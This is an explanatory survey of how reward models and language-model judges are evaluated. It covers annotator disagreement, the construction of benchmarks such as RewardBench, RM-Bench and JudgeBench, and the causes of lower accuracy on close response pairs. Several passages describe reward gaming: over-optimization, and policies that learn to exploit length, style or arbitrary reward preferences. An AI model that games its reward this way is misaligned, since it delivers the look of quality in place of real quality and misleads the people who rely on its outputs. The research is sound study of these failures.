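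Other evidence suggests that taste plays a larger role. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined response pairs from two datasets where annotators disagreed about which response was better, and identified one or more causes for each disagreement. Length played a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other. For example, two responses to "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" were 356 and 53 words long, and neither length is wrong. Ambiguous prompts played a part in 20% and 22% of cases, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%.

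These percentages probably understate how often annotators were indifferent, because the researchers excluded many of the closest pairs by leaving out disagreements in which every annotator reported a tie or a slight preference. They also inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, which can show that two responses differ in length but not that the annotators would choose the same lengths again.

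*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from indifference. People compared research ideas generated by AI systems and were allowed to call a tie. Two people gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they gave opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one person called a tie and the other had a preference. If everyone who called a tie had instead tossed a coin, agreement would have been at most 67%. A forced-choice dataset with that agreement rate could therefore contain few real conflicts of opinion.

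Repeat questions also don't reveal when annotators understand the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each can give consistent answers while judging a different quality. Clearer instructions might resolve this kind of disagreement, but they wouldn't resolve a real difference in taste.

### What more annotators or experts can fix

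Adding annotators helps most when disagreement comes from carelessness. When Stiennon and colleagues replaced one labeler's choice with the most common choice among three, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Training a reward model on many comparisons with one label each can have a similar effect, because the model learns what the labels have in common. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' choices.

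Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, though experts should also catch errors that others miss. In a subset of OpenAI's data where one model wrote all the summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with their labelers 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on real professional tasks, specialists spent an average of over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time.

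Deeper expertise can even bring out differences in standards. Hwang and colleagues found that some experts cared most about whether a report stayed on topic, while others cared more about its citations. When experts reviewed their disagreements with an AI judge about relevance, those working on questions from their own research were less likely to adopt the judge's answer and more likely to call the matter subjective.

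Discussion had a much larger effect at OpenAI, where researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had talked over. Agreement presumably rose partly because they pointed out details that their colleagues had missed. Some researchers may also have gone along with a colleague without changing their own preference.

When people have no preference between two responses, asking more people or better-qualified ones cannot create one. If a pair divides people evenly, the majority vote of a large panel is as arbitrary as one person's choice. Unlike a single forced choice, though, a panel's votes can show that the pair is a tie.

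When people disagree because their tastes differ, a larger panel makes the majority label more predictable but doesn't make people agree. If 60% of people prefer A, one random annotator picks A 60% of the time, a majority of three picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of fifteen picks it 79%. With a large enough panel, a reward model could approach 100% accuracy on these labels even though 40% of users would still prefer B.

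## What do the hard subsets of reward-model benchmarks test?

The hard subsets mostly test whether a reward model can spot a flawed response that looks good. In a typical hard pair, the losing response is fluent and well formatted, but it answers a slightly different question, gets a fact wrong or breaks an instruction. A low score on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward model struggles to choose between two good responses. Only a few test sets come close to comparing two good responses, and in the largest of them, each label is one user's vote.

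### Chat Hard

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its Chat Hard section has 456 pairs from two older test sets.

| Source | Pairs | Losing response |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 37 | Rated 5 or 6 out of 10, against 7 or 8 for the winner |
| LLMBar, natural | 100 | An ordinary chat response that follows the instruction less well |
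| LLMBar, adversarial | 319 | A polished response that misses the instruction |

LLMBar tests whether language models acting as judges can tell which response follows the instruction. In most of its adversarial pairs, the losing response answers a different prompt that closely resembles the real one. If the real prompt asked how to boil an egg, for example, the losing response might be a well-formatted guide to poaching one. Both responses are well written, often by the same model, but only one follows the instruction.

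The MT-Bench pairs in Chat Hard come closest to comparing two strong responses, but they make up only 8% of the subset. Getting all 37 right instead of guessing would raise a reward model's Chat Hard score by just 4 points.

The published results show how differently models can do on the parts. The adversarial column below pools LLMBar's four adversarial sets.

| Model | MT-Bench | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, adversarial | Chat Hard |
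|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 86.5% | 93.0% | 70.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 67.6% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 91.9% | 91.0% | 42.6% | 57.2% |

Starling was right on more than 90% of the pairs that weren't designed to mislead it. Its poor overall score on Chat Hard comes entirely from the adversarial pairs, where it did worse than chance. Qwen had a higher Chat Hard score than Starling, even though it was about 20 points worse on the ordinary pairs. Chat Hard is a good test of whether polish can mislead a reward model, but a poor measure of how well the model compares two responses that both do what the user asked.

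Scores have risen since ArmoRM led the 2024 table with 76.8%. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model that reads the responses together and picks a winner. The model scored 80.1% without guidance and 87.6% with written guidance, which the researchers developed on 100 labelled examples from each section and tested on the rest. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a much smaller judge to list the differences between two responses before choosing, and it scored 82.6%.

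### RM-Bench

Many benchmarks take the winning response from a strong model and the losing one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well by recognizing the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoided this by having GPT-4o write both responses for most of their 1,327 prompts. For factual questions, they prompted GPT-4o to insert an error and had people check the result. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed it. The safety pairs differ more obviously, since many pair a refusal with a harmful answer from an uncensored model.

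In one example, the right response explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes it wrong, but one reward model's score fell only from 4.48 to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong response scored 4.66.

To separate content from style, the benchmark includes three versions of every response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. It compares every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one.

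| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A comparison is "hard" when the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Accuracy varies widely across the three difficulty levels, even though the underlying right and wrong answers are the same at each.

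| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

A reward model with an accuracy of 34.5% over thousands of comparisons must consistently prefer something that the wrong responses have. Random error can't explain the result, because noise in the scores makes the model's choices more like coin tosses, which pulls accuracy towards 50% but never below it.

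A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose the right response has a quality advantage d, the more elaborate style earns a bonus b, and random noise turns the total gap into a probability through the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model:

- normal accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))
- easy accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))
- hard accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − b)))

If b is zero, all three accuracies are equal, and none is below 50%, however small d is. Hard accuracy drops below 50% only when b is larger than d, which means that style counts for more than correctness. BTRM's normal accuracy gives a d of about 0.8, and its easy accuracy then gives a b of about 1.4. With these values, the formula predicts a hard accuracy of 35%, almost exactly the published figure. The formula fits Skywork less well (52% predicted, 46.6% measured), as expected, because it treats all pairs and all differences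 in style alike.

A high score on the hard pairs can also mislead. SOLAR had the highest accuracy on the hard pairs in the published top 20, but it did worse on the easy pairs than on the hard ones, so it seems to have preferred plainer responses. Its accuracy on the normal pairs was 7 points below Skywork's.

Normal accuracy is the most informative of the three for comparisons between strong responses because it largely removes differences in style, although in the chat section the detailed wrong responses are still about 16% longer than the right ones. But one response in each pair contains an error that makes it wrong, so the pair doesn't consist of two strong responses. Reward models missed many of these errors. Averaged over all difficulty levels, Skywork was right on 95.7% of safety pairs, 69.5% of chat pairs, 60.6% of mathematics pairs and 54.5% of code pairs.

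The best overall average in 2024 was 70.1%. Chen and colleagues reached 76.1% in 2026 and call their results state of the art, but their comparison leaves out the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 models. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also claims state-of-the-art results, for a judge that writes new criteria for each pair. The scores below 50% on hard pairs come from 2024 reward models and may not hold for current ones.

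### RewardBench 2

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues drew about 70% of their prompts from real conversations that other benchmarks had not used. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, partly because most prompts have three incorrect responses instead of one, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%.

The table gives scores for the leading reward model in the original paper, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the guidance from Yue and colleagues.

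| Subset | Prompts | Problem with the losing responses | Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | DeepSeek with guidance (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a constraint that a program can check | 66.3% | 76.1% |
| Mathematics | 183 | The answer is wrong | 77.6% | 84.7% |
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| Safety | 450 | They handle a risky request wrongly | 96.7% | 96.4% |
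| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4% | 92.3% |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several others are right | 81.2 | Not tested |

The averages on the five subsets that both teams tested are 84.7% and 86.8%. The comparison is rough because Yue and colleagues set aside 100 prompts per subset to develop the guidance. That left only 60 prompts for precise instruction following, so the 76.1% score on that subset could easily be off by 10 points.

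Focus uses the same principle as LLMBar. One prompt asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the losing responses discuss its environmental effects or American public opinion instead. The near-perfect score suggests that the best reward models now seldom make mistakes on this kind of comparison, which makes up most of Chat Hard.

Precise instruction following has the lowest scores and is the subset most like a comparison between strong responses. The team added a constraint to each prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u", and used a program to check which responses obeyed it. All four responses to a prompt come from the same model, because with responses from different models it would be unclear whether a poor response that obeys the constraint should beat an excellent one that doesn't. In one example, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics"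 with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All the responses correctly trace the word to the Greek *politikos*, but three omit some of the emojis.

Skywork-Reward-V2's score of 66.3% is better than it sounds, because a prompt counts only if the model ranks the correct response above all three others. On each prompt it got wrong, it lost at least one of the three comparisons, so its pairwise accuracy was between 66% and 89%. The errors also involve requirements, such as including emojis, that a short program can check perfectly. A reward model that overlooks missing emojis may still be good at judging which of two explanations is clearer.

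Some of the losing responses in the factuality comparisons came from models told to make subtle mistakes, and others came from models that made mistakes unprompted. Reward models found the unprompted mistakes harder to detect. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks with deliberate errors, since in practice a reward model has to catch the mistakes that a policy makes on its own.

### How the Ties score works

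The Ties score combines two conditions: every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the margin must be larger than the spread among the right answers' scores.

Here are invented scores from three reward models for the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow".

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.2 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Green | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Violet | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
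| Brown (wrong) | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Margin: lowest right answer minus highest wrong one | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Spread: highest right answer minus lowest right one | 0.6 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Model 1 meets both conditions. Model 3 meets neither, because it ranks brown above violet. Model 2 gets every right-versus-wrong comparison correct, so it would score 100% on an ordinary accuracy test, but it fails the second condition. Its gap of 3.5 between red and violet implies that 97% of people would prefer "red", which is absurd. In RLHF, Model 2 would push the policy to answer "red" every time, much more strongly than it would push the policy away from "brown".

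The highest Ties score in the original paper was 90.6, from a judge built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Skywork-Reward-V2 led the overall table with a Ties score almost 10 points lower, so a model that is good at picking the better response isn't always as good at recognizing a tie. Ties has only 102 prompts, though, and recognizing that "red" and "green" are equally good answers is much easier than recognizing that two letters of condolence are equally good.

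### JudgeBench and PPE

Both of these benchmarks use responses that models wrote naturally, without instructions to make mistakes.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from difficult exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. They sampled several answers to each from GPT-4o and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each of the 350 pairs has one correct and one incorrect answer, both in GPT-4o's usual style. They reasoned that a model that can't reliably solve a problem will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

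The five reward models in the study scored between 59% and 64%. Four of them got exactly half of the 42 programming pairs right. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 80.9% overall and got every programming pair right.

Scores for reward models and language-model judges are not directly comparable here. A judge's verdict can depend on which response comes first, so Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. A reward model scores each response separately, so order makes no difference and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simple prompt as no better than guessing, but it is about twice the 25% that a guessing judge would score under their rule.

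JudgeBench mainly measures whether a judge can solve the problem. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions when asked directly and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly with a better prompt. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 64.6% and 64.3%. A low score is strong evidence that a model can't verify difficult reasoning, but it has little bearing on how well the model chooses between two correct solutions.

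*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One of its two parts, like JudgeBench, pairs right and wrong answers from the same model to questions with a checkable solution. The best reward model tested averaged 69% on this part. A baseline that judged responses by length was right on only 31% of the programming pairs, so the longer answer in those pairs was usually wrong.

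The other part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The team chose 20 leading models already trained with RLHF, expecting their responses to be harder to separate. Of the test sets in this section, this one looks most like the comparisons reward models make in practice. Excluding ties, the best reward model agreed with 66.6% of the votes, and a group of language-model judges agreed with 68.6%. Skywork-Reward-V2's 79.8%, mentioned earlier, came from this test.

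These votes have no objective check. Each pair has only one user's vote, so it is unknown how much label noise limits the accuracy a reward model can reach. The 20 models that wrote the responses ranged from GPT-4o to much weaker 7-billion-parameter models, so in some pairs the responses are neither close in quality nor both strong.

### Do benchmark scores predict results?

Reward-model benchmarks predict best-of-N results well, at least when the candidates vary in quality. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's *RewardBench 2* score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive subset, while Focus and Ties were among the least predictive.

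However, the team deliberately used a modest language model to write the responses. When they tried stronger ones, too many of the 16 responses were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation of 0.87 therefore shows that the benchmark predicts how well a reward model separates good responses from bad ones, but the benchmark may not predict how well it chooses among 16 good ones.

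The link is much weaker for RLHF. The same team trained one policy with 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | *RewardBench 2* score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the same model family as the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones from the same family | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
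| Two from the same family, trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three from a different family | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

A very bad reward model ruins the policy, but above a score of about 50, higher scores bring no visible benefit. In the first row, the lowest-scoring reward model produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one. The three reward models from a different family had the best benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. They were also the best at choosing among 16 responses, so the problem was specific to training.

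The evidence for other benchmarks is weaker. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between *RM-Bench* scores and the performance of trained policies, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. But they used only four reward models, and the 0.55 correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Frick and colleagues tested whether reward-model benchmark scores predict how real users rank the models trained with those reward models. They took nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to pick better and worse responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models in Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of the final ranking, with a correlation of about 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ranking.

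With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team had compared many measures before choosing the best. The negative result for RewardBench is also weaker evidence than it appears, because all nine reward models had high RewardBench scores, which left little variation to correlate with anything. It does suggest that small differences near the top of that leaderboard are not worth pursuing. Four of the nine trained models did no better with users than the original Llama model.

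### Which subsets compare strong responses?

In most of these tests, the two responses look alike but differ greatly in quality, because one of them is wrong. In the table, "close" means close in quality.

| Test set | Are both responses strong? | Are they close? | Is the label objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard, MT-Bench pairs | Fairly | Fairly | No, it comes from ratings |
| Chat Hard, LLMBar adversarial pairs | No, one misses the instruction | No | Yes |
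| *RM-Bench*, normal and hard | No, one is wrong or unsafe | No | Mostly |
| *RewardBench 2*, precise instruction following | Yes, apart from the broken constraint | Often | Yes, a program checks it |
| *RewardBench 2*, factuality | No, the losers contain errors | Sometimes, if the error is minor | Mostly, two language models must agree |
| *RewardBench 2*, mathematics | No, the losers are wrong | No | Yes |
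| *RewardBench 2*, safety and focus | No | No | Mostly |
| *RewardBench 2*, Ties (right answers only) | Yes | Yes, equal by design | Yes |
| JudgeBench | No, one is wrong | No | Yes |
| PPE, checkable answers | No, one is wrong | No | Yes |
| PPE, human votes | Often | Often | No, it is one user's choice |

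## Why does accuracy fall?

Much of the fall occurs because good responses tend to be close in quality, and any noisy score makes more mistakes on close pairs, whether the responses are good or bad. Bai and colleagues gave this as one of three reasons why their model's accuracy fell on pairs of high-scoring responses. They also suggested that their training data contained too few very good responses, and that telling sophisticated responses apart may take more skill. Some evidence supports both suggestions, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

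### Good responses are close together

A simple calculation shows how much closeness can do alone. Suppose the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's score equals true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.7. For two responses picked at random, the chance that the better one gets the higher score is

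accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

which comes to 1/2 + 1/6, or 67%.

If both responses come from the top tenth in quality, the average difference between them shrinks from 1.13 to 0.44. The noise is as large as before, so it reverses their order more often. Accuracy falls to 57%, and better reward models lose even more percentage points.

| Correlation between score and quality | Accuracy on random pairs | Accuracy when both are in the top tenth |
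|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 57% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 71% |

A bell curve is symmetric, so two responses from the bottom tenth would give the same figures. In this model, accuracy falls because the responses are close in quality, not because they are strong. Choosing the top tenth by score, as in Anthropic's threshold test, gives the same result as choosing it by true quality, because score and quality are interchangeable in the calculation.

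Closeness in quality could easily explain the other drop that Anthropic reported, from 74% accuracy on responses from its original language model to 67% on responses from its RLHF policies. The bell-curve model gives this drop if the quality of responses to a prompt varied about 37% less for the RLHF policies. That is plausible for policies trained towards a single target, but without an independent measure of the variation, the calculation shows only that closeness could explain the whole drop.

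Annotators also mislabel close pairs more often. Sun and colleagues calculated how often an annotator would correctly label a pair of responses from the same language model. They assumed that the quality of the responses followed a bell curve and that a correct label was more likely when the difference in quality was larger. At one level of annotator skill, 77.8% of labels would be correct. If the responses varied half as much in quality, the same annotator would label 67.5% of pairs correctly. A reward model trained on close pairs therefore learns from more labeling errors, and developers then use it for harder comparisons.

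### Few excellent responses to learn from

Developers often train a reward model on responses from an early version of the policy. As the policy improves, its responses become less like the training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimization, in which the reward score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, to this shift. It shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses gives a statistically inconsistent estimate for later policies, so even unlimited data from the starting policy would not correct it. Retraining the reward model during RLHF, with more weight on responses the current policy is likely to produce, led to better policies for summarization and chat.

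Reward models also lose accuracy when they are tested on a different preference dataset from the one they were trained on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) includes results for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on three different datasets.

| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
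| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On each test set, the models trained on other data did 4 to 12 points worse than the one trained on matching data. This shows that these models are less accurate on unfamiliar data. It doesn't show that a lack of excellent responses in the training data caused the drop, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in who judged the responses (GPT-4, for UltraFeedback).

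Accuracy can also fall because the two responses in a training pair are too alike. Sun and colleagues tested this by treating an existing reward model's scores as the true quality of ten responses to each prompt. They built "similar" pairs from the two middle-ranked responses and "diversified" pairs from the best and the worst. Simulated annotators then labelled the pairs, making more mistakes on close ones. Reward models trained on the similar pairs were often little help in choosing among new responses, while those trained on the diversified pairs did well. Comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to be further apart in quality, recovered much of the loss.

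The researchers also report that randomly chosen pairs were about as close as the similar ones on average, so ordinary data collection may have the same problem. This is surprising because, if quality follows a bell curve, two random responses should be more than four times as far apart as the middle two of ten. Random and similar pairs may seem alike only when compared with the diversified pairs, which should be nearly three times as far apart as random ones. The experiment also can't show whether the similar pairs failed because their labels were noisier or because they offered less contrast to learn from.

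Training on pairs with no real difference can harm a reward model. In an example from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), a reward model scores "Color motion-picture photography" at 7.719 and "Color cinematography" at 7.469, though they are equally correct answers to the same question. One training method pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, treating the first as chosen and the second as rejected. Training on this pair would widen a gap that shouldn't exist, and the reward model could widen it only by learning to prefer certain wording.

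### Subtle differences take more skill to see

More capable reward models gain the most accuracy on subtle comparisons, as we would expect if a model's skill affects its accuracy. However, most of the evidence comes from pairs in which one response is wrong.

*RM-R1* (2025) trains language models to reason in writing before they choose a response. The model first solves the problem if the prompt is about mathematics or coding, or writes a list of weighted criteria if it is a chat prompt. This training raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 74.3% to 83.1% on RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs, while its accuracy on the easier chat pairs fell from 95.8% to 95.3%.

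Some of that gain would have come from any training on preference data, so a fairer comparison is with the same model trained on the same data to give only the answer. Over that baseline, reasoning added only 0.5 points on RewardBench as a whole, where reward models already did well, but 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on a third benchmark, RMB.

Size alone seems to help less. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model that outputs only a score, had the highest RewardBench accuracy of the models compared in *Think Twice* (2025), at 95.1%. On RM-Bench it scored 70.9%, barely above an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model at 70.1%. *Think Twice* also introduces a 14-billion-parameter model that picks a few criteria, looks for problems, and then rechecks the responses with those problems in mind. It scored 92.1% on RewardBench and 85.9% on RM-Bench. The paper concludes that reasoning clearly helps only in models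 with more than 14 billion parameters, but its own 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.0% on RM-Bench, so the method probably matters as much as the size.

These gains don't always carry over to easy pairs. The judge that Chen and colleagues trained to list differences before choosing was right on 73.1% of RM-Bench's chat pairs, compared with 69.8% for the best model from any other team. But on RewardBench's easy chat pairs it scored 89.4%, lower than 13 of the 14 models from other teams.

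Reasoning also doesn't always make a judge better at training policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories at every size tested, yet judges that gave only an answer trained better story-writing policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Still, accuracy on a fixed set of stories evidently doesn't guarantee accuracy on the stories a policy learns to write.

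*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that strong writers make comparisons harder. The researchers had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge whether each other's answers were correct. Every question had a known answer, so disagreement between annotators did not affect the results.

Mistakes by strong models were much harder to catch. On mathematics, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other visible errors, whereas strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

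Part of this drop may come from judges trusting polished solutions more, since they also accepted more of the correct solutions from strong models. But that can't explain all of it. Even if the Qwen judge's acceptance of correct solutions had risen from 70% to 100%, the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect solutions would have fallen from 69% to 59%.

A more capable judge didn't fix the problem either. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge shrank when the solutions came from strong models, because both judges missed most of the errors in those solutions. The judges assessed one solution at a time, so the size of the effect on comparisons between two solutions is unknown.

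### Random errors and systematic errors

A reward model can choose wrongly because of random noise or because it consistently favors something irrelevant, such as length. This kind of bias matters most when the real difference between the responses is small. Suppose the better response would score 3 points higher in a clear pair and 0.2 points higher in a close pair, but the model adds 0.5 points to the longer response. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these accuracies.

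| Pair | No bonus | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter | Average with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (gap of 3) | 95.3% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| Close (gap of 0.2) | 55.0% | 66.8% | 42.6% | 54.7% |

The length bonus hardly matters on the clear pair, but it determines which response is more likely to win on the close pair. If the better response is longer half the time, average accuracy on close pairs still falls by only 0.3 points. A reward model can therefore have a strong length bias that an accuracy of 55% doesn't reveal, and a policy trained on its scores would learn to write longer responses.

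RM-Bench's below-chance scores show that some reward models favour style over correctness. Training can cause this. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a judge only for picking the labelled winner, it learned to use length and formatting, which often predict the label, and then generated plausible criteria to justify its choice.

A confident tone can have the same effect. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a set of human-written comparisons, including one about how American presidential elections work. One response admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other gave a fluent explanation but said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 to win. (The correct numbers are 538 and 270.) The reward models strongly preferred the second response. The researchers suggest that human-written responses were unfamiliar to models trained only on machine-written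 ones, so this example also fits the explanation about missing training data.

The order of the responses can also sway language-model judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most judges favored whichever came first when comparing two similar answers written by GPT-3.5. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reversing the order led to inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama3-8B. Random verdicts would be inconsistent on only half the pairs, or two-thirds if a tie were an equally likely third verdict, so Llama3-8B's 76% is a sign of a real preference for one position.

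The order in which two responses are presented seems to matter more when they are close in quality. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) had judges compare scientific papers and found that their verdicts were more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart, though the effect was weak. The strength of the responses may also matter. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that irrelevant additions affected judges more when the original response was good.

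Some of these biases have shrunk. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found little bias towards longer responses. Two judges in commercial use still had severe position bias, even though they almost always gave the same verdict when asked again. Their errors were systematic, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal them.

Reward models can also have consistent but arbitrary preferences. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One Skywork reward model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3. It gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, and Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that such differences don't average out like noise, because they depend on the response itself and a policy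 can learn to exploit them.

### What ten reward models had in common

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) looks for errors in the labels as well as in the scores. The researchers trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, changing only the order of the training examples. For each pair, they averaged the ten score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so on those pairs the models tended to prefer the response the annotator had rejected, even after training on that label.

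They then sorted separate validation pairs by the average gap and had GPT-4 judge them.

| Group of 500 validation pairs | GPT-4's agreement with the human label |
|---|---|
| Largest positive gaps | 95.6% |
| Gaps near zero | 54.4% |
| Most negative gaps | 16.4% |

When the average gap between the reward models' scores for two responses was near zero, the human labels matched GPT-4's hardly more often than chance. In one such pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses ask what kind the user wants. The average gap was 0.003, and the standard deviation across the ten models was only 0.22, so the models scored the responses about equally rather than favoring different ones.

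The most negative gaps probably indicate wrong labels, since ten reward models and GPT-4 all disagreed with the annotator. GPT-4 and the reward models may also have shared a preference that the annotator didn't have.

Wang and colleagues next divided the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. The two tenths with the lowest gaps produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation pairs. The next two produced models that were right about half the time, and the other six produced models that did better than guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths also produced models that did better than guessing.

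That doesn't prove the annotators' mistakes followed a pattern. These pairs were selected using the ten models because the pairs' labels contradicted the rest of the data, so reversing the labels would make them informative even if the mistakes were careless.

Training on the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps didn't produce the best model. These pairs were so easy that the model quickly learned to tell the responses apart by surface features. This qualifies Sun and colleagues' finding that the most diverse pairs make good training data, because a bigger difference helps only if the reward model still has to use quality to tell the responses apart.

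Averaging ten such models removes errors that depend on the order of training, but not errors they all learned from the same data. Reward models built from different data and base models disagree much more. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models two at a time and selected the response pairs on which their preferences differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better response in each pair.

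Agreement with Claude averaged 50% across the ten models because the method selects pairs on which models have opposite preferences. Individual models ranged from 25% to 92%, on about 90 pairs each. If the disagreements had come from random noise of similar size in every model, all ten would have been near 50%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which had led the original *RewardBench 2* table, scored lowest. The result shows that reward models have their own characteristic errors. It doesn't show that these errors are more common on pairs of strong responses, because the method selected pairs for disagreement rather than for how close the responses were in quality.

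### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could match strong and weak pairs for closeness in quality by showing each pair to 15 people and keeping those where, say, 70% to 80% chose the same response. Other people would rate each response by itself, to sort the pairs into strong and weak. Researchers should not use a reward model to choose the pairs, since its mistakes would affect which ones counted as strong. Detecting a difference between 70% accuracy on weak pairs and 65% on strong ones would take about 1,400 pairs of each kind.

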